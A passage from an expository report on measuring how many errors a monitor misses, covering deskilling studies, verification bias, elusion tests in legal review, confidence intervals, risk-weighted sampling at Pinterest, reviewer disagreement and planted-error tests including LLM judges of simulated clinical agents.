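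Sánchez also warns that an explanation produced after a prediction can make people trust it more without helping them tell right from wrong. Evidence that the reader can verify should be more useful. If a monitor flags a dose in a clinic note and shows the sentence in the transcript where the doctor gave a different one, the reader can check the flag in seconds. But the nurses' test did not examine such evidence, and it would help only with flagged passages, not with errors the monitor misses.

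Training is another common suggestion. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. Half received advice with serious errors in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. The course therefore didn't prevent the bad advice from harming their reasoning, but since every participant had taken it, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

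### Skill after long use

People who grow used to a monitor may perform worse without it. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. Four centres in Poland had introduced software that marks possible polyps during the examination. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

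That is consistent with a loss of skill, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other explanations. The patients who had colonoscopies without the software may have been different in the second period, and detection may have changed with the season or for some unrelated reason. After a statistical adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower once the software had arrived, but the adjustment can only correct for differences that the researchers recorded. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors might have been just as capable but made less effort without it.

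A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

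| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the software was removed (95% confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher). If the two studies' measures are comparable, this group is unlikely to have had a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but a smaller one remains possible.

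Both results may be right. Budzyń and colleagues studied unassisted colonoscopies while the same doctors were regularly using the software in other colonoscopies. Pedersen and colleagues studied doctors after they no longer had the software, and suggest that any loss may fade once people stop using it. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

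The Norwegian trial has its own weaknesses. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 months between the first and last periods to improve through practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period, and the mix of patients had changed by then.

An organisation could test for such a loss among its own readers by hiding the monitor's verdict on a random sample of documents every few months. Random selection would keep readers from saving the easy documents for unassisted work. A comparison group that never saw the verdicts would help separate the monitor's effect from other changes over time.

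## Measuring sensitivity by sampling real work

The invented monitor's 90% sensitivity is an assumption. An organisation with a real monitor has to measure sensitivity, which it can't do from its ordinary records. Suppose readers check all 1,089 flagged documents perfectly and find 90 errors. The monitor's precision is then about 8%. Its sensitivity would be 90% if it had missed 10 other errors, 47% if it had missed 100, and 8% if it had missed 1,000, but the readers would find the same 90 errors in each case. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to read documents that the monitor did not flag.

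Ignoring this leads to *verification bias*, which arises when people are more likely to check an item because the test flagged it. Medical researchers know the problem well, since few doctors order a biopsy after a normal scan. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found | Estimated cases among all patients |
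|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

The scan caught 50 of the 55 cases found by biopsy, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. Scaling each group up to all its patients gives 67 cases caught and 50 missed, a sensitivity of about 57%. The correction assumes that the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans were typical of all 400. If doctors chose them because they seemed unwell, the scan missed fewer than 50 cases and 57% is too low.

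Verification bias used to be common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

### The elusion test

Lawyers have a routine way of checking what a classifier missed. In a lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every document that is *responsive*, meaning relevant to the other side's request. When there are millions of documents, software ranks them and people read only those that seem promising. In an *elusion test*, reviewers then read a random sample of the discarded documents. The share that turns out to be responsive is the *elusion*. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, describe it as the precision of the unreviewed pile. For a monitor, the calculation has two steps:

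missed errors = elusion × number of unflagged items

sensitivity = errors found ÷ (errors found + missed errors).

The invented monitor misses 10 errors in 98,911 unflagged documents, so its elusion is about 0.01%. A monitor that flagged nothing would miss every error and still have an elusion of only 0.1%. Elusion is therefore hard to interpret without the second step.

A 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave shows how far the two can diverge. It compared a generative AI tool with an older kind of classifier, which worked alongside 24 human reviewers, on 45,004 documents from a public archive about opioids. One of its authors, Keeling, in *Results Are In*, reports that only 3% of the documents discarded by the older workflow were responsive. Yet that workflow had found just 64% of the responsive documents, compared with 88% for the AI tool. An expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents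 and found only 73 responsive ones. The older workflow had missed about 26 of these, which is 3% of the roughly 880 sampled documents it had discarded but more than a third of the 73. (Keeling was writing on the website of Relativity, the company that sells both products.)

The same workflow's elusion test had reported 100%. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that the test sampled only documents the software had never sent to a reviewer, so it missed responsive documents that reviewers had read and wrongly marked as irrelevant. The software also learned from those wrong labels.

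ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* works through a hypothetical case of 5 million documents. Reviewers have marked 250,000 as responsive and 750,000 as irrelevant, and have never read the other 4 million. A sample of the unread pile suggests that it contains 80,000 responsive documents, so recall seems to be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. Sampling the other two piles shows that only 225,000 of the documents marked responsive really are, and that 300,000 of those marked irrelevant are responsive too. Recall is then 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. Its author, Douglas Forrest, works for an e-discovery company and advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, and he chose the numbers to make his point. But American courts have accepted the argument in at least two large cases and required samples from every pile.

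In the invented documents, too, someone who sampled only the unflagged documents would miss the 27 flagged errors that the human reader wrongly dismissed. On average, they would estimate that the process stopped 63 of 73 errors, or 86%, when it actually stopped 63 of 100. Finding errors among the dismissed flags takes much less reading, because one in 38 of those 1,026 documents contains an error, compared with one in nearly 10,000 unflagged documents.

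### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a reader takes 3,000 unflagged documents at random and finds no errors. If a share p of all unflagged documents contained an error, the chance of drawing n documents without one would be

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The largest plausible p is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

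p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

This is the *rule of three*. With 3,000 clean documents, the error rate could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence, which would mean about 99 missed errors among the 98,911. The monitor's sensitivity would then be 90 out of 189, or about 48%. At five minutes a document, it takes 250 hours of reading to establish only this lower bound.

To show that it catches at least 90%, the reader has to rule out more than 10 missed errors, an error rate of about 0.01%. By the rule of three that takes about 29,700 clean documents, or nearly 2,500 hours. (The rule is slightly too cautious here, because the sample is a large part of the pile. Allowing for that reduces the number to roughly 25,000.)

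If the monitor has missed 10 errors, a random sample of 29,700 documents will contain about three of them, and the chance that it contains none is about 3%. A monitor with exactly 90% sensitivity would therefore almost always fail this test, and only a much more sensitive one would be likely to pass.

Legal reviewers have often used a much smaller sample. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on 2,399 documents, the number that gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. On the unflagged pile, that margin would be nearly 2,000 documents, about 20 times the number of errors in the whole collection. It is calculated for the worst case, in which about half the documents are responsive, so it is far too wide when almost none are. But even by the rule of three, 2,399 clean documents could still mean as many as about 124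 missed errors. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects to quoting such margins at all, since "a margin of error of ±2%" is only an indirect way of saying that somebody sampled about 2,400 documents.

### When the sample contains an error

The rule of three applies only when the sample contains no errors. Otherwise, the usual choices are the *Clopper–Pearson* (or exact) interval and the *Wilson* interval.

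The upper limit of a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is the error rate at which a sample would contain the observed number of errors or fewer 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which it would contain the observed number or more 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of samples, whatever that rate is, but this guarantee usually makes it wider than necessary.

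The Wilson interval contains every error rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, where each candidate rate supplies its own standard error. For x errors in n documents, its limits are approximately

[x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)] ÷ (n + 3.84).

This interval covers the true rate about 95% of the time on average, but somewhat less often for some rates. The simpler textbook interval uses a single standard error calculated from the observed rate. It fails badly when errors are rare, because a sample with no errors gives a standard error of zero, and the interval then contains only an error rate of zero.

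For 3,000 unflagged documents, and taking the 90 flagged errors as known, the results are:

| Errors in the sample | Estimated missed errors | Estimated sensitivity | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 43% to 100% | 42% to 100% |
| 1 | 33 | 73% | 33% to 99% | 33% to 94% |
| 3 | 99 | 48% | 24% to 82% | 24% to 73% |

(The exact interval for a clean sample starts at 43% instead of 48% because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at that end, and the rule of three allows 5%.)

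An exact interval is the safer choice when an organisation has to defend a claim that its monitor catches at least a given share of errors. Wilson's interval is more useful for routine tracking because it is narrower and still contains the true value 95% of the time on average. But the lower limit, which is what matters to anyone worried about missed errors, hardly differs between the two. Reading more documents would make a far bigger difference than changing the formula.

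A single document moves the estimate from 100% to 73%. Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in a published study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. In that study, 122 of the 435 participants had the definitive examination. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which one missed case would have reduced to 70%.

Webber (2012) points out in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that this fragility gives people who evaluate their own systems a reason to sample too little. A smaller sample is less likely to include a missed error, which works in their favor if they report only the estimate. Suppose the invented monitor had missed 100 errors, so that its true sensitivity was 47%. A random sample of 500 unflagged documents would still contain no errors about 60% of the time and give an estimate of 100%. Reporting the interval removes the advantage, because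 finding no errors in 500 documents is consistent with almost 600 missed errors overall.

When people decide to stop also matters. Legal teams often re-estimate recall after each batch of documents and end the review as soon as the estimate passes the target. Lewis and colleagues prove that this usually leaves recall below the target, because the team stops when the estimate happens to be high. In their simplest example, every document is responsive and the target is 50%. If the team tracks a random sample of 10 documents and stops once it has reviewed five of them, its average recall is about 45%. An organisation that kept adjusting its monitor's threshold until a sample showed 90% recall would have the same problem. It could avoid this by drawing a fresh sample of a fixed size once the threshold is final.

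### Sampling by suspicion

A reader checking a random sample spends most of their time on documents that are obviously sound. If the monitor gives each document a suspicion score, the reader can sample more heavily from those that came close to being flagged. The estimate stays correct on average as long as it accounts for the unequal chances of selection.

Suppose 8 of the 10 missed errors are among the 4,000 unflagged documents with the highest scores, and the other 2 are among the remaining 94,911. The reader checks a random half of the first group and a random 1% of the second, about 2,950 documents in all. This is *stratified sampling*, in which each group, or stratum, has its own sampling rate.

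Each error then counts as one divided by its document's chance of selection. An error from the first group counts as 2 because the reader sees half of those documents, and an error from the second counts as 100 because the reader sees one in 100. On average, the reader finds four errors in the first group, which count as 8, and 0.02 in the second, which count as 2. The estimate therefore averages 10 missed errors, the true number. A random sample of the same size would contain only 0.3 errors on average, so this method gives the reader far more errors to learn from.

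The reader can give each document its own chance of selection instead of sorting documents into separate groups, as long as the reader records every chance and none is zero.

Uneven weights have a cost, which statisticians often summarise as the *effective sample size*:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights.

If all weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of documents. Here 2,000 documents have a weight of 2 and 949 have a weight of 100, so the effective sample size is only about 1,030. For a quantity unrelated to the suspicion score, such as average document length, these 2,949 documents would be about as informative as 1,030 chosen at random. For errors, the sample can be much more informative than that, but only if the errors have high scores.

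### Pinterest's daily sample

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design, which Pinterest, the image-sharing service, has used every day for over a year. Pinterest uses it to measure what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. User reports are a poor guide to that share, partly because some people don't report content they were looking for.

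Each item that anyone saw that day gets a weight:

weight = Cᵛ × (sᵞ + ε).

C is the number of views and s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents v and γ set how strongly views and risk affect selection. In production both are 1, so an item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score. An item with no score yet gets a stand-in score, such as the day's median.

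The small positive number ε keeps every item's chance of being sampled above zero. Without it, items with a risk score of zero would never be sampled. Weighting could not correct for this, because no sampled item would represent the excluded ones, and the estimate would leave out any violations among them however long the system ran.

A large language model then judges each sampled item against the written policy. Before Pinterest uses a model and prompt for this, it compares their verdicts with the majority votes of three human reviewers. People also continue to check a random part of each day's sample. The risk score affects which items are sampled but not the verdicts.

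To estimate prevalence, Pinterest divides each sampled item's views by its chance of selection. It then divides the sum of these values for violating items by the sum for all sampled items. With both exponents at 1, the views cancel and each item counts in proportion to 1 ÷ (s + ε). If two items have equal views but scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the first is about nine times as likely to enter the sample and counts about a ninth as much when it does.

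In three policy areas, violations made up 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as large a share of the sample when the risk score was used as when items were sampled by views alone. Dobi and colleagues withhold the underlying rates as confidential, so outsiders can't check how precise the estimates are. They do publish a simulation of 300,000 items, 0.5% of which break the policy. With samples of 10,000, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the range of the estimates by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the range by a further 15% or so, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the items sampled. With γ at 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the range was 2.9 times as wide as at 1 because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

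Pinterest measures prevalence, but the same kind of sample could measure a monitor's sensitivity if it included both flagged and unflagged items. The estimate would be the weighted number of violations the monitor flagged, divided by the weighted number of all violations in the sample.

### Errors with low scores

All of these designs work best when the errors have high scores. A *blind spot* is a class of errors that a monitor systematically misses, usually by giving them low scores. If the same scores guide the sampling, the reader will seldom see those errors either.

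In the two-group example, two missed errors have low scores, and the reader has a 1% chance of selecting each. About 98% of the time, the sample contains neither, and the reader typically estimates 8 missed errors and a sensitivity of 92%, close to the truth. In the other 2% of cases, the sample contains one of them, which counts as 100 missed errors. The estimate then jumps to about 108 missed errors, and the estimated sensitivity drops to 45%. The method is correct on average over many samples, but an organisation that reads one sample a year gets only one of these results.

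Clean samples are more misleading when the monitor has a larger blind spot. Suppose there were 50 low-scoring errors instead of 2, perhaps because the monitor did not have the organisation's new price list. Its true sensitivity would be about 61%, but the reader would still find none of those 50 errors in about 60% of samples and would typically report a sensitivity of 92%. A plain random sample of 3,000 documents would be much more likely to give some warning, since only about 17% of such samples would contain no errors.

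Concentrating on suspicious documents therefore weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from a clean result. If a check of 1% of the low-scoring group finds no errors, that group could still contain about 300 missed errors, by the rule of three. Even if the 8 errors in the other group are known exactly, the reader can be confident only that the monitor catches at least 23% of errors. A clean random sample of 3,000 documents would support a minimum more than twice as high.

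The effective sample size does not reflect this because it depends only on the weights. In another simulation by Dobi and colleagues, the risk score became much worse at separating violations from other content. The estimates stayed correct on average but their range widened by 63%, while the effective sample size barely changed. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violations in each sample. This count would not reveal a blind spot either, because a sample can contain many familiar violations and no unfamiliar ones.

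When a few heavily weighted items dominate a day's estimate, Pinterest's system flags the day, and experts review the items with the most influence. This is a sensible response to an error that counts as 100. The error should stay in the estimate even if it looks like a freak result, because the estimate is correct on average only if such errors count in full on the rare occasions when they appear. The reader could also search for similar documents to help establish how large the blind spot is, but can't simply add them to the original sample because they weren't selected at random.

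It also helps to choose some of the documents to read at random, or by something other than the monitor's score. For example, the organisation knows when it changed a policy, so it could sample heavily from documents that depend on a recently changed one, where the monitor may miss errors.

### When the reference standard is wrong

So far we have assumed that the reader recognises every error in the sample, but real readers disagree. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues studied barristers reviewing documents for a lawsuit in Ireland worth about $1 billion. Pairs of barristers received the same briefing, and each read a tenth of the other's documents. Depending on the review, the two agreed on 56% to 97% of the shared documents. Solicitors who knew the case well checked some of the reviews,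 but they disagreed with the barristers about as much as the barristers disagreed with each other.

Such disagreements can greatly change the result of an elusion test. For each of ten categories of document, the original pair and a second pair ran an elusion test on the same review. In one category, the original pair's test gave a recall of 89% and the second pair's gave 15%. In another, where the definition of a relevant document was vague, both tests gave nearly 100%. Harbison and colleagues think recall came out so high there because the reviewers could justify calling almost everything in the sample irrelevant.

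They argue more generally that reviewers apply a stricter definition of relevance during an elusion test, since finding fewer relevant documents makes the review look better. This explanation is plausible, but their results give it mixed support, and the evidence that the pairs disagreed is stronger. The second pair had no earlier work to defend, yet its test gave the higher recall in six of the ten categories and the lower in only three. Some of the researchers also developed a rival to the software whose elusion tests they criticise.

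A reader's mistakes can push measured sensitivity in either direction. The table shows what would happen on average if a fallible reader checked all 100,000 invented documents:

| The reader's mistakes | Errors reported among flagged documents | Errors reported among unflagged documents | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Misses 30% of all errors | 63 | 7 | 90% |
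| Misses 6% of flagged errors and 61% of unflagged ones | 85 | 4 | 96% |
| Wrongly reports an error in 0.1% of sound documents | 91 | 109 | 46% |

If the reader misses the same share of errors in flagged and unflagged documents, the misses cancel out in the sensitivity estimate, but the shares will rarely be equal. Errors that got past the monitor may also be harder for a person to see, and a reader who knows that the monitor passed a document may look less closely. The third row uses the catch rates from the earlier example of a reader who can see the monitor's verdicts. Hiding the verdicts and mixing flagged documents with unflagged ones would reduce the difference in catch rates and make errors more common in the reader's pile.

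Even when the errors the reader misses cancel out in the estimate, they make a sample with no reported errors weaker evidence. If the reader catches only 70% of errors and reports none in 3,000 documents, the monitor could have missed up to about 141 errors instead of 99, and its sensitivity might be as low as 39%.

False reports do the most damage because there are so many sound documents. A reader who wrongly flags one sound document in a thousand adds 99 missed errors that don't exist, almost ten times the number of real ones. Pinterest has the same problem with its language model, and tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false reports. It also has a formula for correcting its reported rates when false reports become a problem.

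A second reader can remove most false reports with little work, because the first reader will report errors in only a few of the sampled documents. But checking only the reported errors introduces verification bias into the reference standard as well, because nobody finds the errors that the first reader missed.

The Redgrave study shows how a partial second review can mislead. After judging the 1,000 documents without help, the expert reconsidered 151 that he had marked as not responsive but the AI tool had flagged. He could now see the AI's reasoning, and he changed 10 of them to responsive. Cameron concludes that the expert had originally missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%, but adds that without a second expert, nobody can tell whether the AI's reasoning corrected the expert's mistakes or merely persuaded him. The expert also did not reconsider the documents he had marked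 as responsive.

The second look could only help the AI, which had flagged all 10 of the changed documents. Adding them to the reference standard would raise the AI's recall from 88% to 89%. The older workflow's recall could move from 64% to anywhere between about 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the 10 it had found. A fairer check would also have included documents that neither system had flagged, and hidden the AI's verdict and reasoning.

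Later events can reveal errors that no reader would find by checking the document. For example, a clinic note may wrongly say that a patient has diabetes, and nobody may notice until the next appointment. But later events are an uneven reference standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the definitive X-ray examination. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared during follow-up, so a scan that missed a clot would have been counted as correct if the clot dissolved unnoticed.

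Checking different items against different standards is called *differential verification*. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that it can bias results in either direction. For a monitor, it will usually make sensitivity look too high. Readers check flagged documents straight away, but an error in an unflagged one is counted only if it causes trouble that somebody notices and traces back to the document.

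The resulting figure also changes with time. Suppose half of the invented monitor's 10 missed errors are discovered within a year and the rest within five years. Its sensitivity would appear to be 100% on the first day, 95% after a year and 90% after five years, although the monitor had not changed. A newer monitor would look better than the one it replaced because there had been less time for its missed errors to be discovered. A fair comparison would follow up both monitors' documents for the same length of time, so a comparison based on a full year of follow-up would have to wait a year for the new monitor's results.

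## Measuring sensitivity with planted errors

Sampling real work is slow because the reader finds so few errors. An alternative is to plant a serious error in each of a set of documents known to be sound, then count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 270 of 300, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 86% to 93%. Supporting a similar claim by random sampling could take tens of thousands of real documents.

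*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) builds a test set from planted errors for the usual reasons: natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to label. Whoever plants an error also knows exactly where it is, and so can check that the monitor found that error and did not flag the document for some other reason. In *FLAWS* (2025), a test with errors inserted into scientific papers, a model gets credit only if a passage it points to matches the inserted error.

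The 90% is a fact about planted errors. Using it as the sensitivity for real errors requires four assumptions:

1. Planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.
2. Nothing gives them away as planted.
3. The mix of error types matches the mix in real work.
4. The monitor or reader behaves the same way in the test as in ordinary use.

### From software to airport X-rays

Software engineers were planting errors by the 1970s. In *error seeding*, usually credited to Harlan Mills of IBM, one person adds bugs to a program and others test it without knowing where they are. Suppose the testers find 40 of 50 seeded bugs, or 80%, along with 24 bugs that were there already. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, the program originally had 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30 bugs of its own, and six remain. (A related method uses the overlap between two inspectors' findings instead of planted errors.)

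*Mutation testing*, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described in 1978, measures how well a program's automated tests detect errors. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as "less than" replaced by "less than or equal to". If every test still passes on a changed copy, the tests have missed the change. A tool can make thousands of these changes with little effort, but only of kinds that someone has written a rule for. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so no test could detect them.

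Airports plant errors during live work. *Threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The security officer then learns whether they caught it. Many countries require the system. Under European Union rules, officers whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested learned monitors by adapting mutation testing to AI agents that look up patient records and place medical orders in a simulated hospital system. Ghafouri started with 193 runs that had passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter set of rules, and made 416 copies with one error each. The errors included acting on the wrong patient, ordering ten times the right dose, and skipping a required laboratory check. Six LLM judges assessed the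 faulty copies and the originals separately.

The original, correct runs were essential as a comparison. When the judges saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the originals and about the same share of faulty copies whose error left the answer unchanged. Counting only the planted errors would have given a sensitivity of over 50%, although the errors caused none of those flags. When the judges saw the full record of each run, they flagged 84% of the faulty copies on average and about 6% of the originals.

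### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a detector's score depends on both the detector and the test set, because how a test set is built determines which errors it contains. Planted errors can be simpler than natural ones. *OptArgus* (2026), which tests for errors in mathematical models written by AI, added a set of natural outputs partly because a natural output can contain several interacting errors, while each planted example had a single clean one. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) cites Guerreiro and colleagues' argument that synthetic errors in machine translation differ fundamentally from the ones translation systems make.

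A detector can do better on planted errors than on real ones, and the size of the gap has to be measured case by case. *HalluGen* (2025) trained a detector on planted errors to find false detail in restored images. Its AUROC was 0.91 on planted errors that contradicted the original measurement and 0.77 on those that did not. On the outputs of real restoration systems it was 0.73, so a developer who had tested only the first kind of planted error would have expected much better performance than the detector delivered.

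Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) provide a more encouraging comparison in *HalluPeer*. They used a language model to insert false claims about the reviewed papers, such as a wrong number or a misattributed result, into human-written peer reviews, then trained detectors on the altered reviews. Separately, two experts checked 1,161 real reviews against the papers and found false claims in 20.

| Detector trained on planted errors | Planted errors caught | Real errors caught | False alarms, planted set | False alarms, real reviews |
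|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 20 of 20 | about 13% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 16 of 20 | about 11% | 23% |

(The false-alarm rates for the planted set follow from the published precision and recall.)

Both models' sensitivity to real errors is compatible with their sensitivity to planted ones. With only 20 real errors, the exact 95% interval runs from 83% to 100% for the larger model and from 56% to 94% for the smaller. The experts may also have missed some subtle false claims, which would count as sound text and make the detectors look more sensitive than they are.

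The false-alarm rates differ more clearly. The sound reviews in the planted set may have been easier to recognise as sound, because a filter had kept only those that agreed with the conference's summary of the reviews. Real reviewers also quote exaggerated claims from the paper, which the detector can mistake for the reviewers' own. An organisation should therefore measure false alarms on its ordinary documents, even if it measures sensitivity on planted errors.

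### Signs that an error is planted

Airport officers recognise some projected threats as artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 images with projected threats from one European airport. By their ratings, 24% had a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26% showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In all, 34% had at least one of these problems. The figure was 65% when the system projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it used a bag.

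Officers at this airport caught 88% of projected threats, and Riz à Porta and colleagues think this rate overstates how many real threats they would catch. Even if officers caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the rest, so the unrealistic images alone cannot explain a very large gap. But an image can look realistic and still be easier to spot than a real threat. The officers also rarely see real bombs, so they may not know what a realistic one looks like.

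Projecting threats only into bags would remove most of the unrealistic images. Riz à Porta and colleagues advise against this, because officers might then stop looking carefully at trays.

A learned monitor can pick up traces of editing that no person would notice. In the peer-review test, a language model had written the false sentences and people had written the rest, so a detector could score well by recognising machine-written text. When Lin and colleagues used two other models to write the errors, the results barely changed. The detector therefore didn't rely heavily on one model's quirks, but it may have relied on features that all three models share. Its success on real reviews is better evidence that it had learned something about false claims.

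A direct way to check whether judges react to the editing itself is to make harmless edits with the same tool that plants the errors. Ghafouri reordered fields or added a trailing zero in 60 correct runs and found little sign that the judges reacted to these changes. Lin and colleagues discarded rewritten sentences that kept their original meaning, but these would have made useful controls.

### The mix of errors

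A monitor's overall sensitivity is an average over types of error, weighted by how common each type is. Ghafouri's results show how much the weights can matter. When the judges had the full record, a majority vote caught these shares:

| Planted error | Number planted | Caught by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% |
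| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 100% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 95% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 90% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 85% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 35% |

The judges caught 87% of the planted errors overall, but the number planted of each type does not reflect how often agents make that type of error. If half of all real errors were misreported values and the rest followed the proportions in the table, the same judges would catch about 65%. If agents never misreported values, the judges would catch 95%. Results by type are therefore more useful than the total, because an organisation can reweight them once it knows how common each type is in its own work.

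That doesn't help with a type that nobody planted. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of planted errors, and equally many of the real errors they represent. But 20% of real errors are of a kind that no one thought to plant, and the monitor catches 10% of those. Its true sensitivity is

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 10% = 78%.

Among the 100 serious errors in the invented documents, the monitor would miss 22 instead of the expected 5. Planting more errors of the familiar kinds would not reveal this. With 10,000 of them, the interval would narrow to about 94.6% to 95.4% but would still be wrong for real errors. If the monitor's performance on the unplanted kind were completely unknown, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 76% to 96%.

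Estimating what share of errors are of kinds that were not planted requires real errors, such as those found by sampling or reported by customers. If 40 real errors were all of kinds already planted, other kinds could still make up as much as about 7.5% of the total, by the rule of three. This limit assumes that the 40 errors are typical, but customers tend to report the errors that are easiest to notice.

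### Behaviour in the test and in use

A monitor needs the same evidence and instructions in the test as in use. Judges given the full record of each run in a test would do far worse in a product that gave them only the final answer. A new model version or a reworded prompt also requires a new test.

The share of faulty items in a test set matters less for a learned monitor than for a person. A monitor that assesses each document with no memory of the others cannot adjust to a test set in which half the documents are faulty. Human readers soon notice that faults are common, and then they miss fewer of them. Evans and colleagues limited this effect by adding only a few cancer cases to ordinary screening.

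Planting errors in live work makes errors more frequent, which changes the sensitivity being measured. An airport measures its hit rate on officers who regularly see projected threats. If the airport stopped projecting them, the officers' hit rate on real threats would probably fall, and the airport would no longer have projected threats with which to measure the drop.

### Planting errors to keep people alert

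The same effect can be useful if the aim is to help people find more errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with students who searched for a T among L-like shapes. In the first, 102 students each saw 250 ordinary displays without help and 250 with help. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays, and the students never learned whether they had been right.

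For about half of the students, the help was 50 *probe trials* scattered among the ordinary ones. Each contained a T, and afterwards a red circle showed where it was. This raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. These students found significantly more of the ordinary targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. For the other students, the researchers put 50 extra displays in one block in the middle, half of them with a T. This worked about as well.

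The second experiment had two targets, a T and an O. When every probe contained the same target, students got better at finding that target but not the other. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a similar result from an earlier baggage experiment by Wolfe and others, in which a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. In the case of the monitor with 78% sensitivity, planting familiar errors would likewise not help human readers find the fifth of real errors that are of a kind nobody planted.

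Eye tracking in the third experiment, with 32 students, suggests why. One target appeared in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%. Students found 75.6% of ordinary targets when there were probes and 68.0% when there were none. With probes, they looked earlier at shapes that resembled the more common probe target, but did not examine more items before giving up.

The fourth experiment, with 81 students, tested whether feedback was necessary. Hit rates rose from 68.7% to 74.4% with probes, and the gain did not differ reliably between students who got feedback on the probes and those who did not. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because students who received it found more targets overall. But their advantage did not depend reliably on whether the block contained probes, so those students may have been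 better searchers.

Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets are a better use of time than a second reader. In Australian breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe imitated this with student searchers and compared it with a protocol in which only one person first read each image. That person used the time saved for *catch trials*, extra images that always contained a target and came with feedback. The catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Reviewers then checked the images the first reader had flagged.

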